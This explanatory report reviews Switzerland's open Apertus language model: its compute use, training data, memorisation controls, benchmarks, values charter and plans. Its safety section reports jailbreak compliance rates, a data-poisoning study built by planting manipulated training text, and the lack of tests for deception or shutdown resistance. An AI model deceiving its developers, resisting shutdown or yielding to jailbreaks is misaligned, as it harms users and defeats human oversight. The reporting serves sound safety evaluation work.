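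Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reported that Apertus uses a significant share of public computing resources. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus community, acknowledged debate about how to allocate them. The article does not name any critics or describe what they want instead.

There is a good argument for giving one project so much computing time. Training a large language model takes thousands of chips working together, and dividing the same hours among fifty teams would not produce one. Other researchers can build on the finished model without repeating the training. Schlag also counts among the results a working AI platform on Alps, which helps later projects whatever people think of Apertus.

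The argument depends on whether people use the model, and on who decides the cost is worthwhile. Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut lead Apertus with Schlag, and both sit on the committee that allocates the initiative's resources. Sanders and Schneier, who strongly support public AI, point out that the project is largely independent of Swiss political institutions and that its scientists want to keep it that way. Scientific independence is valuable, but it is a weaker reason for keeping political institutions out when a project uses more than a third of a national facility's chips for months.

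It is also unclear which computing budget Apertus draws on. The EPFL AI Center describes the 10–20 million GPU hours for 2025 as an addition to the initiative's core research, which suggests that Apertus had separate hours. But the initiative lists Apertus, under the title "Swiss LLM", among the projects with computing grants. If its hours came from the 2025 pool, Apertus could have used half of that pool or even all of it. If they were separate, other applicants lost less, but the initiative as a whole used more of Alps than its published figures suggest.

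The question will become more pressing with Apertus 2.0, which the team plans to train on Alps and release in 2027. Schlag expects it to be up to ten times as large as the first model. The computation needed for training grows roughly with the size of the model multiplied by the amount of text, so a model ten times the size, trained in the same way on the same text, would need about 60 million GPU hours. That is almost two-thirds of what Alps's Grace Hopper chips can supply in a year. The real figure will probably be much lower. Schlag promises that the larger model will cost no more to run, which suggests a design that uses only part of the model for each word, and this also reduces the computation needed for training. But even 20 million hours would equal the most that the initiative planned to give all its applicants in 2026.

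## What has it built, and how does that compare with its mission?

The institute's main product so far is Apertus, an open language model released in September 2025. It met the founders' most concrete goal, a first national language model, and its larger version exceeds the 50 billion parameters they had described as an opportunity.

The founders also promised openness, trustworthiness and "Swiss values", which are harder to judge.

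### How the team trained Apertus

The technical report *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes the model in more than 100 pages. ACL, a leading conference on language technology, published the work as *Apertus* (2026).

Apertus comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The team trained both on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most of the text came from public collections of web pages, and the team added more code and mathematics as training went on. Training the larger model took about 6.74 × 10²⁴ calculations. The researchers estimate that its main training run used about 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity, roughly 6% of what CSCS expected to use in 2025.

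Apertus's training text covers 1,811 languages, and about 40% of it is not in English. The model may not handle all of them well, since rare languages are about as rare in the text as they are on the web, and the team tested it in 94. But it beat Meta's Llama 3.3 at translating between German and all six written varieties of Romansh, Switzerland's smallest official language.

The researchers also improved the training method. In a trial, a 3-billion-parameter model with their design learned as much as a standard Llama-style model from 30–40% less text.

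### Opt-outs, personal data and memorised text

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell AI companies' crawlers to stay away. Developers who respect these files usually check them only when they collect a page, so a page from 2015 stays in the data even if its owner objects later. The Apertus team applied the objections retroactively:

1. It ranked websites by how much text they contributed, and took the top million in English and the top million in other languages.
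2. It downloaded each site's robots.txt file as it stood in January 2025.
3. It removed whatever the file now blocked from all the web data, going back to 2013.

This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the non-English text. But if the team could not find a site's robots.txt file, it took that as permission and kept the text. Authors also cannot exclude copies of their work on other people's websites.

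To remove personal data, the team searched for email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers (IBANs), which are easy to find because they follow fixed patterns, and replaced them with neutral markers. This process leaves in names, home addresses and medical details, because they don't follow fixed patterns. The team skipped this step for mathematics and code, where it caused too many false alarms.

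To stop the model from reciting its training text, the team used a technique called Goldfish loss. A language model normally learns by predicting every token in a text from the tokens before it. With Goldfish loss, it skips about one token in 50:

L = −(1/|G|) Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₍<ᵢ₎)

Here P is the probability that the model gives to the correct token xᵢ, Gᵢ is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for any other, and |G| is the number of tokens not skipped. The 50 tokens before each position determine whether its token is skipped, so a passage has the same gaps every time it appears. If the model later starts to reproduce the passage, it has to guess at each gap and soon drifts from the original.

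To test this, the researchers planted passages from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly old books, between 1 and 128 times in the training data. They then gave the model the start of each passage and measured how closely its continuation matched the original, on a scale from 0 to 1. Even passages planted 128 times averaged about 0.18, roughly the same as passages they had not planted.

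Of 10,672 passages, 22 were exceptions that scored 0.7 or more, all from famous texts such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution. The web has many copies of these with different line breaks, which shift the gaps, so the model can learn from one copy what it missed in another. Nobody owns the copyright to these works, but the model could presumably learn popular song lyrics in the same way.

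Following the rules also made the model worse at some tasks. When the researchers removed fine-tuning data with unsuitable licences, a trial model's average score on 13 benchmarks fell from 44.3% to 41.7%. Its score on one version of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 51.3% to 25.3%. The researchers accepted the lower scores as a consequence of developing the model responsibly.

The initiative has kept its promise of openness better than its other promises. The team went beyond the founders' qualified pledge by releasing the weights, code, intermediate versions and the means to rebuild the training data. The OSAI Index, an outside comparison of AI models' openness, lists the base model's training data as released and documented.

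### Version 1.5

In July 2026 the team released version 1.5, which accepts images and audio as well as text. According to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5*, the new version also reasons better, follows instructions more closely and is better at using tools (other software it can call).

For Apertus v1.5, the researchers continued training the existing models, the 70-billion-parameter one on another 2 trillion tokens and the smaller one on another 4 trillion, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*. The new version can take in 262,144 tokens at once, four times as many as before. It also has an optional thinking mode, in which it works through a problem before answering, but it cannot use tools in that mode. A technical report, *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), followed in October.

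Apertus has no filter on its output, so the initiative handles requests to delete personal data by changing its training data and publishing new weights at least twice a year. It advises users to download the new weights every six months, but nobody can force them to replace their old copies. Deletion may also be incomplete in version 1.5, because a model that continues from version 1.0 could retain what version 1.0 had learned.

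In June 2026, the team also released Apertus Mini, a set of 16 small models for computers with less memory. CSCS now runs Apertus 1.5 as a service for its own users, so Swiss academics don't need their own hardware to use it.

### Who uses it

People had downloaded Apertus more than four million times by September 2026, as Ibrahim reported in Swissinfo. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one person can download a model many times and never use it. Lavrovsky, the project's community lead, knew of at least 70 deployments outside the project and over 100 modified versions. The number of deployments could be higher, because anyone can run the model without telling the team.

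The documented uses include:

- **Translation in Ticino.** The canton uses an adapted version to translate administrative documents. Its migration office benefits most, because it handles personal papers in many languages and can translate them without sending them to a commercial provider.
- **Medicine.** EPFL researchers used Apertus as one of the base models for MeditronFO, a framework for building fully open medical models, which Netzwoche's *EPFL macht Apertus und Co. fit für das Gesundheitswesen* (2026) covered in June.
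- **Southeast Asian languages.** AI Singapore built a version of its SEA-LION model on Apertus. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Ibrahim that it chose Apertus because researchers need to know exactly what data went into a model.
- **Journalism.** The Basel news site Bajour runs Apertus on its own machines to prepare local political news and to search years of transcripts from the cantonal parliament.

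Through a partnership with Lumo, the AI assistant of the Swiss privacy company Proton, the Apertus researchers get voluntary feedback from its users and plan to use it to improve the model, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026). Commercial developers collect such feedback from their own products, but a university team has few ways to get it.

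The clearest successes have been with Ticino, Bajour and AI Singapore, which all wanted control over their data or knowledge of how the model was made. A more capable closed model would not have given them that.

### How well it performs

In the team's own tests, version 1.0 of Apertus was much weaker than other models of its size at coding, mathematics and reasoning. The table compares the fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter model with two open-weight models, whose developers release the weights but not the full training data, and with OLMo 2, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI. All scores are percentages.

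| Test | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (MBPP) | 47.0 | 41.8 | 75.6 | 74.6 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 30.8 | 44.3 | 60.3 | 67.8 |
| Reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 64.2 | 64.1 | 86.6 | 82.7 |
| Advanced science (GPQA) | 30.6 | 35.0 | 59.6 | 46.9 |
| Regional knowledge in 44 languages (INCLUDE) | 58.2 | 52.9 | 71.9 | 70.0 |
| Knowledge of Switzerland (SwitzerlandQA) | 67.2 | 62.2 | 74.3 | 70.0 |

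GPQA is a multiple-choice test with four options per question, so guessing would score 25%. Perhaps more surprisingly, Llama, from the American company Meta, and Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, also did better than Apertus on questions about Switzerland that the Apertus team wrote itself.

Openness explains only part of the gap. OLMo 2 is also fully open and has less than half as many parameters as Apertus, but it was clearly better at mathematics. Apertus did better on regional knowledge, where its wider range of languages helps. Hernández-Cano and colleagues note that most of the other models had extra training by reinforcement learning, which uses feedback on whether a model's attempts at problems succeed. Apertus 1.0 had no such training for mathematics and code.

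Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, an AI company in Ticino, estimated that Apertus 1.0 was already about two years behind the best US models at launch. This is one developer's judgement, but his company works extensively with Apertus and praises its translations, so he does not seem hostile to it. The benchmarks also make his estimate plausible, because Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5 were nine months to a year old when Apertus came out and were not the best models of their time.

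Artificialy and the Zurich digital agency Liip both say that version 1.5 has narrowed the gap. Liip tested it in ZüriCityGPT, which answers questions about the city, alongside GPT-5.6 Luna, which Liip's *Apertus 1.5* describes as the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. Josef Kruckenberg of Liip told Ibrahim that Apertus now gives more useful answers and more often declines to answer when it lacks information. But it still lagged in faithfulness, Liip's most important criterion, which measures whether the sources support every part of an answer. A city can hardly use a chatbot that gives unsupported details about permits or taxes. Liip had not used Apertus in any client project by September 2026.

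Some errors come from the software around the model. In one of Liip's tests, Apertus got Zurich's population wrong partly because the search system had given it an outdated source.

The team replies that people are judging Apertus by the wrong standard. Lavrovsky says it is a foundation for others to adapt and was never meant to rival ChatGPT, and Schlag says the project is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". This is a fair answer to someone who expected a Swiss ChatGPT, but a weaker one to the comparison with Llama and Qwen, which organisations can also download and adapt. An organisation that only wanted a capable model to run on its own machines would have had little reason to choose Apertus 1.0. The reasons to choose it are its documented data, its treatment of opt-outs and its languages.

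At the launch, Jaggi said in EPFL's *Apertus* that the team wanted to provide a "blueprint" for trustworthy and sovereign AI. Apertus has done well by that standard, because other public institutions can now see in detail how to train a large model and what goes wrong.

### Teaching it Swiss values

The founders left "Swiss values" undefined. The Apertus team later drew up a list of values and a way to score answers against it.

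The list, the Swiss AI Charter, has 11 articles on subjects such as accuracy, preventing harm, privacy and collective decision-making. The researchers drew on Swiss traditions including neutrality, federalism and consensus. They then asked 163 Swiss residents whether chatbots should follow each article. Among the roughly 88% who passed an attention check, about 91% of the answers were yes and 3% were no.

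These results are less impressive than they look. The survey shows that Swiss people accept the charter, but people in many other countries might too, because few people anywhere would object to a chatbot that is accurate and polite. Respondents ranked collective decision-making, arguably the most Swiss article, among the less important ones.

To apply the charter, the team collected several possible answers to each of a set of controversial questions. The team then gave the charter to another language model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which scored each answer from 1 to 9 and compared the five highest-scoring answers in pairs. For ordinary questions, the team used a ready-made scoring model built on Meta's Llama.

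The team then trained Apertus on these scores with a method called QRPO, which Matrenok and colleagues had published in 2025. It compares each answer with ten that Apertus gave to the same question before this training. For example, an answer that scores at least as well as eight of the ten gets a reward of 0.8. Training makes answers with high rewards more likely. In the team's trials, QRPO did about as well as DPO, a common alternative, on the 8-billion-parameter model and better on the 70-billion-parameter one.

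To check the judge, the researchers had a model make a good answer worse step by step, then tested whether the judge ranked the versions correctly. But they used Qwen3-32B for both jobs, and a model may easily recognise flaws it introduced itself. It is also a little awkward that a project about digital sovereignty relied on a Chinese company's model to judge which answers best reflected Swiss values. The team plans to open the charter to wider public input, which would improve the list of values but not the judge.

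### Safety research

The initiative's research areas include alignment and security, and it funds separate safety projects, but Apertus shows in the most detail how this work is done in practice.

Before the release, the team ran standard tests for bias, toxic language and harmful requests. On HarmBench, which measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, the 70-billion-parameter model complied 31.9% of the time. Llama 3.3 did worse, at 38.8%, but Qwen2.5 (10.6%) and the European model EuroLLM 22B (8.0%) did better. Most of the failures came from jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. When testers asked directly for something harmful, Apertus complied 10.3% of the time.

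The researchers chose not to make Apertus resistant to jailbreaks, because anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. They left this protection to whoever deploys the model, and tried to keep harmful material out of the training data instead. For nine languages, they removed the 5% of web documents that a classifier rated most toxic. This approach is sensible, but it leaves a careless deployment with little protection.

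Safety training often works less well outside English, but Apertus's scores varied fairly little across the 12 languages in the LinguaSafe test. The team acknowledged that it could not test every language in the training data.

Apertus also reproduces biases found in large commercial systems, according to *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* (Ibrahim, 2025). Openness lets researchers look for the source of such biases in the training data, but it does not remove them.

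The initiative's researchers have also published separate papers related to safety. Xu and colleagues found in 2025 that language models reproduce a text more readily when prompted with its opening words than with a later passage. The Apertus team later found that this pattern does not seem to hold for models trained with Goldfish loss. Developers who prompt a model only with the openings of texts could therefore miss some of what it has memorised.

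Almost all of this work is about reliability and misuse today, while a smaller part bears on risks from more capable AI. The team manually tested whether Apertus would help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and found nothing serious enough to delay the release. It also planted a small amount of manipulated text in the training data so that researchers could study data poisoning, in which an attacker changes a model's behaviour by tampering with its training data. Under Article 10 of the charter, humans must keep ultimate control and the AI must not seek power or try to preserve itself.

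Writing that rule down is much easier than checking that a capable model follows it. None of the safety benchmarks for version 1.0 tests whether a model would deceive its developers or resist being shut down. This gap mattered little for a model this weak at reasoning, but it will matter more as the team adds tool use and builds larger models. *Switzerland’s open AI model could help guard the web* (Ibrahim, 2026) describes a similar problem in cybersecurity, where the abilities that help defenders can also help criminals. The initiative cannot take back an open model once people have downloaded it, so it would need to run such tests before a release.

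### What comes next

SNAI's January 2026 memorandum with Stanford could help with such tests, because it covers methods for evaluating models. But the partners have only agreed to explore joint work, so the memorandum should not count as an achievement yet.

The plan for Apertus is more definite. Jaggi told the IT company ti&m that the team would release a new version twice a year, starting with the summer 2026 update. A completely new model with a "mixture-of-experts" design would follow toward the end of 2026. Such a model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token, so it can have far more parameters without needing much more computation to run. The team had looked into this design for the first Apertus but had not tested it enough to risk using it.

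The new model is probably Apertus 2.0, which the official roadmap now lists for 2027, according to Ibrahim. Its design would fit Schlag's promise of a much larger model with the same running costs. If it is Apertus 2.0, the date has slipped by at least a few weeks. On 20 November 2026, the Swiss AI Initiative still presented version 1.5 as the latest version on the Apertus website.
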